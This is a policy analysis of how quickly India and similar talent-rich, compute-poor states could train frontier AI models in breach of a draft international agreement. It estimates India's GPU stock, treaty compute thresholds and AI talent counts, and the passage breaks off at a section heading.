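# How quickly India and other states with many engineers but few AI chips could build frontier AI

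## What breakout time means for a state with engineers but few chips

Breakout time, in discussions of AI agreements, is the time a state would need to get a prohibited AI system working, counted from the day its government decides to build one. An agreement that limits advanced AI protects its members only if they can notice a violation and respond within that time. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted one, mainly with the United States and China in mind. In May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and models.

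Breakout time is harder to judge for states such as India, which ranks second in one count of the world's AI researchers but holds well under one per cent of the world's AI chips. A breakout looks much closer judging by India's researchers than by its chips, and how close it is depends on what it has to produce. The least demanding model that an agreement might prohibit takes about a thousandth of the computation that a leading laboratory now uses for its best model.

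*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough guess for all such states. It suggests that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The paper bases its guess on a comparison of countries by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. But how far a country's companies trail the leaders today, while chips are on sale and no government is rushing, is weak evidence of what the country could do once its government decided to catch up. A determined government might move much faster, but it might also find that nobody will sell it anything. A better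 estimate has to start from what the state has and what it wants to build.

### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout means a state's decision to build an AI system that an agreement prohibits, and the work that follows. Breakout time runs from that decision to a working system, and detection time runs from the same decision until other states know of it. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that breakout there commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. Nuclear inspectors aim for "timely detection", a phrase that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces to the standard safeguards agreement.

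Nuclear analysts measure breakout time to an exact endpoint, when a state has enough uranium gas for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* warns that the state would still have to design and build the explosive device after that. Estimates for AI need an equally definite endpoint. Without one, two analysts could agree on every fact about India and still give estimates that differ a hundredfold.

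The economist Li Gan has written down how the two times fit together. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader and a follower both pause, and the follower then secretly resumes. Let *D* be the delay before the leader finds out, *ℓ* the time it needs to restart its own program, *R* the time left in the agreed pause, and *T* the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader restarts while still ahead if

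min(*D* + *ℓ*, *R*) < *T*.

In Gan's worked example, *T* is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two, because computing capacity keeps growing while capability does not. A ten-month detection delay is therefore tolerable on the first day but too long a year later. Gan's illustrative numbers assume that computing capacity doubles every six months. For a state that cannot buy chips, *T* shrinks only as fast as chips or better methods reach it.

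### Chips, operations and models

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia or a TPU designed by Google. Developers connect thousands of them into a cluster to carry out a training run, which adjusts a model's parameters (the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model performs well. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs.

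Developers often do not report that total plainly, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. The first relies on training a language model taking roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count. The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds they run, and the share of peak speed they actually reach.

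Because chips differ in speed, H100-equivalents measure a mixed stock by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. The draft agreement sets one H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* instead compares chips by their speed in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which makes one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equal to about 2.3 H100s. The choice of measure makes little difference for most current Nvidia chips, but an older chip with no 8-bit mode counts for about half as much under Epoch's measure as under the draft agreement's.

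The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. One per cent of that is about 150,000. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, so a state that only doubles its stock in that time ends up with a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the total, and that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents.

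Other published national totals are much smaller. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, China 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies a combined 79,000. Those figures add up to less than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so they must leave out most of the world's chips. They are still useful for rough comparisons between countries, but a national stock from one kind of count should not be compared with a world total from the other.

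Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a government can run one on its own machines without having trained anything. For the purposes of breakout, however, a state matches that model only if it can train an equally good one itself.

### What a breakout takes besides engineers

Abecassis and colleagues name computing power (compute), talent and data as the core inputs for developing frontier models, those at or near the best of their time. Most of the data is already public, so states differ less in data than in compute and talent. The inputs left to compare are chips, the means of getting more chips, talent, electricity and money.

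People can be the scarce input. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which appears to have struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant chips and data, in part because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. This is only one company, and there are other possible explanations for its troubles. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to those countries, since it includes researchers who were born in one of them and now work in California.

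The number of chips mostly determines how much money and power a state needs. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

In these estimates, a state is talent-rich if its share of the world's AI researchers and engineers, including its nationals abroad, far exceeds its share of the world's chips. It can meet this definition even if none of those people has ever trained a large model. A state is compute-poor for a given model if the chips it could use for one training run would need more than nine months to finish it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that training runs last between two and nine months, and the cutoff here is the upper figure.

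### Three targets

Target A is a new model just over the training limit in the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Each member state would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, submit a register of these clusters within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could go unregistered, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 if they ran in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Their owner could therefore do small experiments but could not break the main limit quickly.

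Scher and colleagues deliberately set that limit low to leave a margin for better methods, since on past trends the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. By their estimate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They call their numbers guesses, and the agreement's technical body could change them. Under the draft, though, an unauthorised run over the limit counts as an attempt at superintelligence whatever the resulting model can do, so training a fairly ordinary model could legally count as a breakout.

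Few chips are enough for this. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train SK Telecom's A.X K2, a South Korean model built under a government programme, on 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs for about 70 days. Each B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the cluster is equivalent to about 1,160 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would perform about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 70 days, nearly three times the limit. It would cross the limit even at 15 per cent.

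The draft also bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP, a limit aimed at models that predate the agreement. A state could therefore violate the draft with less compute by downloading an open-weight model and training it past that limit, which would take about 33 H100-equivalents three months. Target A excludes this route, so it does not mark the earliest possible violation.

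Target B is to match the best open-weight models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis's comparison of these models, *开放权重模型比较*, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the top. The slightly older Kimi K3 is the best basis for estimating the target in FLOP. In mid-2026 it scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, close to the 59.9 of the best closed model at the time, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

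Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters but not the amount of training text. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor used 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If K3 used as many tokens, the same calculation gives 9.7 × 10^24, so target B is about 10^25 FLOP. The true figure is more likely to be higher than lower, because Moonshot may well have used more text and it added a large round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its results. Three times as much compute would not be surprising. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice target B, for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 and a far weaker one than K3, which gives some idea of how much compute better methods have saved.

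Target C is to match the leading laboratories, which would take about 10^27 FLOP, to within a factor of two or three. This estimate is based on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports, from statements by the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia, that the model was trained on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. These are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. A commentator's page, *GPT-6*, says the main training phase ran from about January to July. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the GPUs would perform 8 × 10^26 FLOP in three months and 1.5 × 10^27 in six.

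The table shows the hardware needed to reach each target in a 90-day run, assuming the chips operate at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed and are bought at their 2025 price.

| Target | Final training run | H100-equivalents needed | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a model over the draft treaty's limit | just over 10^24 FLOP | about 325 | $10 million | 0.4 MW |
| B: a match for the best open-weight models | about 10^25 FLOP | about 3,250 | $100 million | 4 MW |
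| C: a match for the leading laboratories | about 10^27 FLOP | about 325,000 | $10 billion | 360 MW |

Extending the training run to nine months cuts the number of chips needed to a third. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as the drafters assume, cuts it by a factor of about 2.5. Neither change moves a target into the range of chip counts for an adjacent target.

A state that could put 20,000 H100-equivalents on one run would reach target A in a day and a half, target B in about two weeks and target C in four years. By the nine-month test, it is compute-poor for C but has ample compute for A and B. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that mid-sized economies "likely face insurmountable barriers to independent frontier AI development". They support this with projected costs of $1.1 billion for the leading training run of 2026 and $6.6 billion for that of 2028. This bleak conclusion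 helps their case for a multinational project, but the arithmetic supports it for target C. It doesn't apply to target A, whose chips cost less than many office buildings. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee 2025) gives a monthly capacity at which the world's largest data centre would reach target B in under a day.

All three figures cover only the final training run. Developers also use computation on experiments to work out how to set up that run, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. An inexperienced team will probably need more experiments and make more failed attempts, so a state with only the number of chips in the table does not have enough to develop the model.

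Target C has also been moving. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records, xAI's Grok-3, appeared only in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027. OpenAI already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. A state that took two years to reach the leaders' current level would still be behind them. If an agreement holds, however, the leaders stop and the target stays fixed, which makes it easier for a violator to catch up.

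Detection time also varies with the target. Scher and colleagues think that clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Other states would therefore almost certainly detect the cluster needed for target C, but they might not find the 325 chips needed for target A, since Scher and colleagues are already unsure about detection at 1,000.

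## Counting the AI chips India can use

The Indian government usually puts the country's public AI compute at 38,231 GPUs, a figure a minister gave to parliament in March 2026 (IANS, 2026). Hardly any of these GPUs belong to the government. They are "onboarded", which means that private companies have committed to offer them through a state-run portal but may not have installed them. Their combined speed is probably about that of 30,000 H100s, or around 0.15 per cent of the combined speed of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The number of GPUs working is lower than 38,231, and the number in use is far lower.

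### How the state buys compute

The portal is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Indian cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. The mission's budget is 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), about $1.1 billion at the exchange rate of mid-2026. Nearly half of that, 4,568 crore, was meant for compute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. The plan at the time was for at least 10,000 GPUs.

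The government invites cloud companies to offer GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) instead of buying these chips itself. Companies bid a price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid becomes the "L1" rate, which the others have to match or undercut. Start-ups, universities and public bodies then apply for time through the portal. The state pays 40 per cent of the bill for eligible users, according to *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). It may pay the whole compute bill for builders of large models, according to a report relayed in Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

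The providers buy and own the chips, and lose money when nobody rents them. A government that decided on a breakout would therefore start with chips that belong to the providers. It could presumably requisition them, but it would still need the providers' engineers to keep them running.

Some bidders seem to have been unwilling to match the lowest price, known as L1. Bidders proposed 18,693 GPUs in the first round, but by March 2025 they had offered only 14,517 at L1 rates. The official total still appears to include all 18,693.

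### From approval to installed chips

The ministry published its first invitation to bid on 16 August 2024, five months after the cabinet's approval. Nineteen companies applied and ten qualified, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). The winners received letters of intent on 7 February 2025, eleven months after approval, and then had six months to install their GPUs. About 17,300 GPUs had been installed by the time of a review meeting on 16 June 2025, according to Outlook Business, citing the Economic Times. By that count, India had a large stock of working chips fifteen months after approval.

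But the bidders had already installed 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs when they offered them, before the programme paid for anything. If the June count includes all of these, the programme had added fewer than 3,000 working GPUs in the four months after the letters went out. Two of the ten winners, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not installed any, and pointed out that they had until 7 August.

So the Indian state spent most of the fifteen months arranging access to hardware that already existed. A government in a hurry could avoid nearly all of that delay, but it would still have to wait for new hardware to be delivered and installed. The programme's only evidence of how long that takes is a contractual deadline of six months, which two large companies were in no rush to beat.

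The second procurement round was faster than the first, which took 25 weeks from invitation to letters of intent. The ministry invited bids for the second round on 21 February 2025 and announced the result 14 weeks later, on 30 May. That round added about 16,000 GPUs and brought the total to 34,333, according to ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Expands Compute Power, Foundation Model Development* (2025).

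By the time of the review meeting, 17,300 GPUs had been installed, about half of the 34,333 approved. The second round's winners had had only 17 days by then, so it would be unfair to judge them by that share. The 17,300 came to 93 per cent of the first round's total, although some of them may have belonged to the second.

By July 2025 the total had risen slowly to 34,381, from 14 providers, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. A third round added about 3,850 units, including 1,050 Google TPUs, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, lists the TPUs as an addition to the 38,000 GPUs, but the total of 38,231 already includes them, since it is the sum of 34,381 and 3,850.

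### The claim of 62,000

Some reports give higher totals. In February 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced another 20,000 GPUs, and Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* reported that they would be added within days. Elets eGov dates the announcement to 17 February and puts the expected total at 58,000. In July, Outlook Respawn's *India’s GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) cited a trade magazine's figure of about 62,000 for the mission's "broader" ecosystem, along with a target of 100,000 by the end of the year.

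The evidence does not support 62,000 as a count of onboarded GPUs. Five weeks after the announcement of 20,000 more, the government told parliament that it had 38,231. Outlook Respawn itself found that the portal still listed just over 38,000 in July. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) described three completed rounds of bidding and a new one that would bring in 10,000 GPUs. The three completed rounds account for all 38,231, so another 24,000 could not have come from them.

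The higher figure most likely includes the GPUs announced in February. A fifteenth provider had joined by August, so the total may be slightly above 38,231. The new round would raise the total to about 48,000, less than half of the year-end target.

### How many GPUs anyone is using

A letter from IndiaAI to its providers gives the clearest picture of use. According to the website veda.ng, which relays an Economic Times report on the letter, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs and IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418, or 22 per cent of the committed chips. In March, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) similarly put use at a fifth. The committed total is about 5,000 below the onboarded total. The GPUs never offered at L1 rates might explain the gap.

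| Stage | GPUs | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | about 62,000 | mid-2026 |
| Onboarded | 38,231 | March 2026 |
| Installed | about 17,300 | June 2025 |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | probably early 2026 |
| In use | 7,418 | probably early 2026 |

Another official figure suggests that use is even lower. By August 2026 the government had sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a news agency's account of a parliamentary reply. All 38,231 GPUs running without pause would supply that many hours in about ten days. That would be a poor result two and a half years after the cabinet's approval.

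The figure almost certainly leaves out the companies building large models, which are the heaviest users. The reply lists 20 model-building proposals separately from the 237 projects. One of those builders, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 17.9 million GPU-hours, which is nearly twice the supposed total for all users.

The subsidies also suggest that the figure of 9.318 million GPU-hours is incomplete. A May 2026 copy of the IndiaAI portal's page *Number of Our Users* gives the total subsidy allocated as about 1,326 crore rupees. At the average L1 rate of 115 rupees an hour, the full price of 9.318 million GPU-hours is only 107 crore. A subsidy cannot be twelve times the full price of the hours it covers, so most of the money must be for compute that the 9.318 million does not include.

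The 1,326 crore rupees would pay for about 95 million GPU-hours if the state covers the entire bill and all users want H100s at 140 rupees an hour. It would pay for about 290 million if the state covers 40 per cent and the average rate applies. Those totals equal 100 and 310 days of running the whole pool, spread over projects of unknown length. This is a respectable amount of compute, but users can be allocated compute without running anything.

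Actual spending is a better guide to how much the chips are used. A committee of the Parliament of India found that the mission spent 19 crore rupees in the financial year 2024–25 and 257 crore in the first nine months of the next. Even if all of that had gone to compute subsidies at 40 per cent of the average rate, it would have subsidised 60 million GPU-hours, or about 65 days' use of the whole pool. Running 7,418 GPUs for a year takes 65 million GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because bills arrive late, but the spending is consistent with the low count in the letter.

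Telecomlive blames slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Interviewees in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) had more specific complaints, including a seven-day limit on leases for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and a stock of chips largely better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. One consultant said that more than 60 per cent of the start-ups asking for access want GPUs to run models.

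A senior official admitted to Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." At the industry's request, the government will probably encourage the providers to sell GPU time at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world. In the new round, it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and hand it out as people apply, rather than subsidising users as they turn up, as it did before.

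Five years of 10,000 GPUs is about 438 million GPU-hours. At the average L1 rate, that would cost around 5,000 crore rupees, more than the mission's original compute budget. Users' payments would recover some of that cost, and cheaper chips would reduce it. But the finance ministry gave the mission 1,000 crore rupees for 2026–27, half of what the electronics ministry had requested.

Uptake is also low in South Korea, where only 51.8 per cent of the 10,104 state-backed GPUs were in use in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*.

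Idle chips are an advantage in a breakout. The government could take them over without cutting anybody off, and if it had already paid for five years of their time, it would not need a new contract. Taking chips rented to foreigners would be more awkward, since customers who suddenly lost their machines would ask why, and other states might hear of it. The pool is dispersed among hundreds of small projects, but a government in the middle of a breakout would immediately concentrate it on "a few deserving players", as a partner at the consultancy EY India told Singh the state should do.

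### Converting the mix to H100-equivalents

The 38,231 chips range from Nvidia's recent B200, which is more than twice as fast as an H100, to small chips about an eighth as fast as an H100. Converting the total into H100 equivalents requires knowing how many of each chip it includes, and that is reasonably clear only for the first round.

Business Standard lists 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s in that round. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so together they count as 14,376 H100-equivalents. The ministry counted 15,120 "high precision" GPUs in the round, which leaves 744 others. These are probably the AMD chips that Business Standard also mentions, at about 1.3 H100-equivalents each in 16-bit arithmetic. The round's remaining 3,573 GPUs must be slower. Typical candidates are Nvidia's L40S at 0.37, Intel's Gaudi 2 at 0.44 and Nvidia's L4 at 0.12, so 0.3 is a fair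 average.

Google's TPUs in the third round are Trillium chips, which count as about 0.93 each. That leaves 18,488 chips from the second and third rounds, nearly half of the total, with no published breakdown. Their average might be 0.3 if they were all cheap chips for running models, or 1.5 if half were B200s. The table uses 0.7.

| Part of the pool | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
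|---|---|---|---|
| First round, H100s and H200s | 14,376 | 1.0 | 14,400 |
| First round, other fast chips | 744 | 1.3 | 1,000 |
| First round, slower chips | 3,573 | 0.3 | 1,100 |
| Google TPUs | 1,050 | 0.93 | 1,000 |
| Chips of unknown type | 18,488 | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.5) | 12,900 (5,500 to 27,700) |
| Total | 38,231 | | about 30,000 (23,000 to 45,000) |

Prices offer a check on the 0.7 figure. In July 2025, after the second round, the government put the average subsidised price of its GPUs at 65 rupees an hour and the price of an H100 at 92 rupees. If price is proportional to speed, the average chip is equivalent to 0.71 of an H100, and the whole pool to about 27,000 H100s.

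Prices follow speed fairly closely, though the B200 and Gaudi 2 are priced slightly low for their speed compared with the H100. veda.ng lists L1 rates of 323 rupees for a B200 and 153 for an H100, a ratio of 2.1, while the ratio of their peak speeds is 2.3. Business Standard gives a rate of 57 rupees for the Gaudi 2, which is 0.37 of the H100's rate, while its speed is 0.44 of the H100's. Correcting for these differences brings the total back to about 30,000. This check would fail if the official average gives each type of chip equal weight regardless of how many there are, which is quite possible.

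So 30,000 is a decent estimate for the onboarded chips. The June 2025 count of 17,300 installed chips converts to about 15,000 at the first round's mix. The present figure is probably higher, since a year and a half has passed and the first round's deadline has passed too. It could be from 15,000 to 30,000, and 20,000 is a reasonable number to plan with.

Those 20,000 chips are also split among 14 or 15 companies, but a training run works best on chips that share a building and a fast network. The largest single grant on record is Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, all from the provider Yotta. Other providers may have larger blocks of chips, but the mission's totals don't show them.

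### India's share of world compute

Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so the article estimates that 12 million were running if installation takes two quarters, or 16 million if it takes one.

India's 30,000 onboarded H100-equivalents are 0.15 per cent of the chips sold. Its roughly 20,000 installed ones are between 0.12 and 0.17 per cent of the chips running. The two comparisons give similar shares, but comparing onboarded chips with running ones would overstate India's share.

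OpenAI's 1.7 million AI chips are almost 60 times as many as the IndiaAI Mission has gathered from all its providers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a single data centre, xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 chips, ten times the Mission's total.

The share is also falling. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple in 2026, as it did in 2025, though a footnote gives a range from double to triple. That range would bring total sales to 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. India has completed no round since the third, and the chips it has onboarded so far would be 0.05 to 0.08 per cent of that total. Another 10,000 GPUs of average quality would raise the share to at most 0.09 per cent.

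According to PIB, India has 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, about 20 times its share of AI chips, but most of that capacity holds ordinary servers. A shortage of buildings or power does not explain why India currently has so few AI chips. At the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that OpenAI's figures imply, 30,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 33 megawatts, under 3 per cent of the 1,280 megawatts that PIB gives for India's cloud data centres.

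### Chips outside the mission

India also has AI hardware outside the mission's pool. The only total meant to cover all of it, about 80,000 public and private GPUs, comes from Introl's *India's GPU Infrastructure Revolution*, a blog post by a company that sells data-centre services. That total deserves little trust, because the same post has one provider receiving its first 16,000 GPUs by July 2025 and the next 16,000 by March 2025, four months earlier.

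If it is accurate, India has about 42,000 GPUs outside the portal. At 0.7 H100-equivalents each, they would add about 29,000 H100-equivalents. That would double India's stock, but only to 0.3 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025. Some private stock does exist, since the ministry noted in February 2025 that companies that had failed to qualify for the first round also had GPUs.

Foreign companies own some of the AI chips in India and will own more when Google and Amazon open their planned data centres. These chips would be less useful to India in a breakout, because the owner can cut off access from abroad, or its home government can order it to. India would then have to seize the machines and get them working without the owner's help.

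The Indian government owns few AI chips. The ministry's reply of February 2025 lists 656 of Nvidia's older A100s in two linked supercomputers, worth about 200 H100-equivalents, and another 1,132 GPUs of various kinds that public institutions were still bringing into service. The mission also plans a state-owned cluster of 3,000 GPUs. By August 2026 the government had ordered a system of about 1.1 exaFLOPS (1.1 × 10^18 operations a second) for a government data centre in Delhi. The system equals about 1,100 H100s if that rating is for 16-bit arithmetic, and considerably fewer if it is for less precise arithmetic. With the equivalent of 1,100 H100s, the government could do a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under four weeks without needing access to chips owned by companies.

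## Counting the people who could train a large model

India has close to six million technology workers. About 1.6 million people there list AI skills on LinkedIn, and about 50,000 have published AI research or contributed to AI models or datasets. Probably fewer than 200 have frontier experience, meaning they have worked on training a large model at or near the best of its time. People call all of these groups "talent", so it is easy to quote a figure in the millions when discussing work that very few people have done.

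| Group | Number in India | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology workers | nearly 6 million | Industry payrolls | Most do work unrelated to AI |
| People who list AI skills | about 1.6 million | LinkedIn profiles | Nobody checks the skills |
| Authors and inventors of AI work | 50,460 | Public records of research, datasets and models | Covers every branch of AI |
| People with frontier experience | no count exists; probably under 200 | A guess from the other figures | Employers rarely say who did what |

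### Technology workers and people who list AI skills

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, put the industry's workforce at about 5.8 million in 2025, including people who maintain banks' software and people who answer customers' calls. The Press Information Bureau (2025) cites Nasscom as saying that India has the world's largest digitally skilled workforce and could retrain 8 to 10 million people for AI-related services by 2030. The retraining figure is a hope for what training courses could achieve. A breakout could draw on the existing workforce for data-centre technicians, network engineers and people to clean training data, and India will not run short of these workers.

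LinkedIn counts members as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have held a job that requires AI skills, such as data scientist. In 2025, 1.01 per cent of its Indian members met this definition, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The share had risen by 120 per cent since 2019. LinkedIn had more than 160 million members in India, according to Storyboard18's *LinkedIn taps India's AI-savvy workforce as membership surges past 160 million*, so about 1.6 million of them counted as AI talent.

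Members choose which skills to list, and someone who has taken a short course in machine learning can qualify. The incentive to list AI skills has also grown since 2019, so part of the rise must come from people describing the same work differently.

ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) reports that more workers list AI skills in India than in any other country. This is probably wrong. AI talent makes up 0.88 per cent of LinkedIn's American members, so the United States has the larger group if LinkedIn has more than about 184 million members there, which it very likely does. India does lead the world on LinkedIn's index of AI skill penetration, with a score of 3.0. But that index compares people in the same occupations, so it shows that Indian engineers are unusually likely to list AI skills, not how many do.

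Despite the figure of 1.6 million AI specialists, Indian companies seem to be short of skilled people. The Dialogue, a think tank, surveyed 308 industry stakeholders and found that a shortage of skilled talent was one of the industry's main constraints, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). Most of these employers presumably want people to build products on existing models, which is easier than training a large one.

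### Authors and inventors

A better starting point is a count by Zeki, a British firm that tracks scientists and engineers through public records of their careers. Zeki looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki found 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. India ranks second only because the count leaves out China.

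Zeki calls these people "top" AI talent, but its counts of them vary widely. HRTech Cube (2024) reported a Zeki count of 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers worldwide. Fourteen months later, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) put the number at 800,000. The Stanford count is based on a figure of 658,000, which excludes China. The field did not grow nearly sixfold in 14 months, so Zeki must have lowered its threshold or found many more records.

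The absolute numbers therefore mean little by themselves. The ratio between two countries should be more reliable, since Zeki presumably applies the same threshold to both. By Zeki's count, the United States has 4.4 times as many authors and inventors as India. Even this ratio might overstate India's position, because a lower threshold includes more people with modest records, which raises the count most in a country with many junior engineers.

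The count also includes people in every area of AI. Stanford HAI lists healthcare and bioinformatics, computer vision and software engineering among the most common specialisms. Somebody who has spent ten years building models that detect tumours in scans knows a lot about neural networks, but may never have used more than eight GPUs at once.

### Adjusting for doctorates

One way to correct for depth is to count only people with doctorates. In Zeki's data, 18.52 per cent of India's authors and inventors hold a PhD, against 41.99 per cent of the American group. The calculation is short:

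India: 50,460 × 0.1852 ≈ 9,300

United States: 220,520 × 0.4199 ≈ 92,600

The adjustment increases the American lead from 4.4 times to 9.9 times and moves India from second place to fifth among the countries that Zeki covers.

| Country | Authors and inventors | Share with a PhD | Number with a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42.0% | 92,600 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51.1% | 17,600 |
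| Germany | 48,520 | 25.8% | 12,500 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 36.6% | 11,500 |
| India | 50,460 | 18.5% | 9,300 |
| France | 18,820 | 40.7% | 7,700 |

How much this comparison matters depends on how much a doctorate matters. If master's degrees count as well, India has about 26,800 people and the United States has about 168,200, or 6.3 times as many. A third of India's group have only a bachelor's degree, the largest such share of any country in the data, and some of them are very good. Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers, did that work without a doctorate.

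The education data are also rough. They rank Germany's AI researchers as less qualified than Italy's, which few people in the field would believe. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki assigns people to an education level while they are still studying for it and carries the last known level forward, so the PhD column probably includes students who haven't finished. Writing a thesis is also poor preparation for much of the work on a large training run, such as finding out why one chip in four thousand is returning wrong numbers.

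### Publications and citations

Publication counts make India look equal to the United States. According to Stanford HAI, India produced 7.55 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2024, the United States 7.29 per cent and China 17.76 per cent. The database covers English-language work and lists no country for 39 per cent of the publications, so the United States could easily be ahead of India. India's total would be about 19,500 papers, or nearly two papers for every five people in Zeki's count.

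Counting the most-cited papers gives a very different result. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, 46 had at least one author at an American institution and 4 had one at an Indian institution. That ratio of 11.5 to 1 is close to the 9.9 to 1 from the doctorate adjustment. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since two more Indian papers would have cut the ratio to under 8 to 1. A paper also counts for India if just one of its authors works there, even if someone elsewhere led the research.

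Citations have become a worse guide to who can train frontier models. Companies working without universities wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024, while companies produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025. The people who know most about large training runs now publish less of what they know, so a count of papers will miss many of them in California and would also miss any who had moved to Bangalore.

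### People with frontier experience

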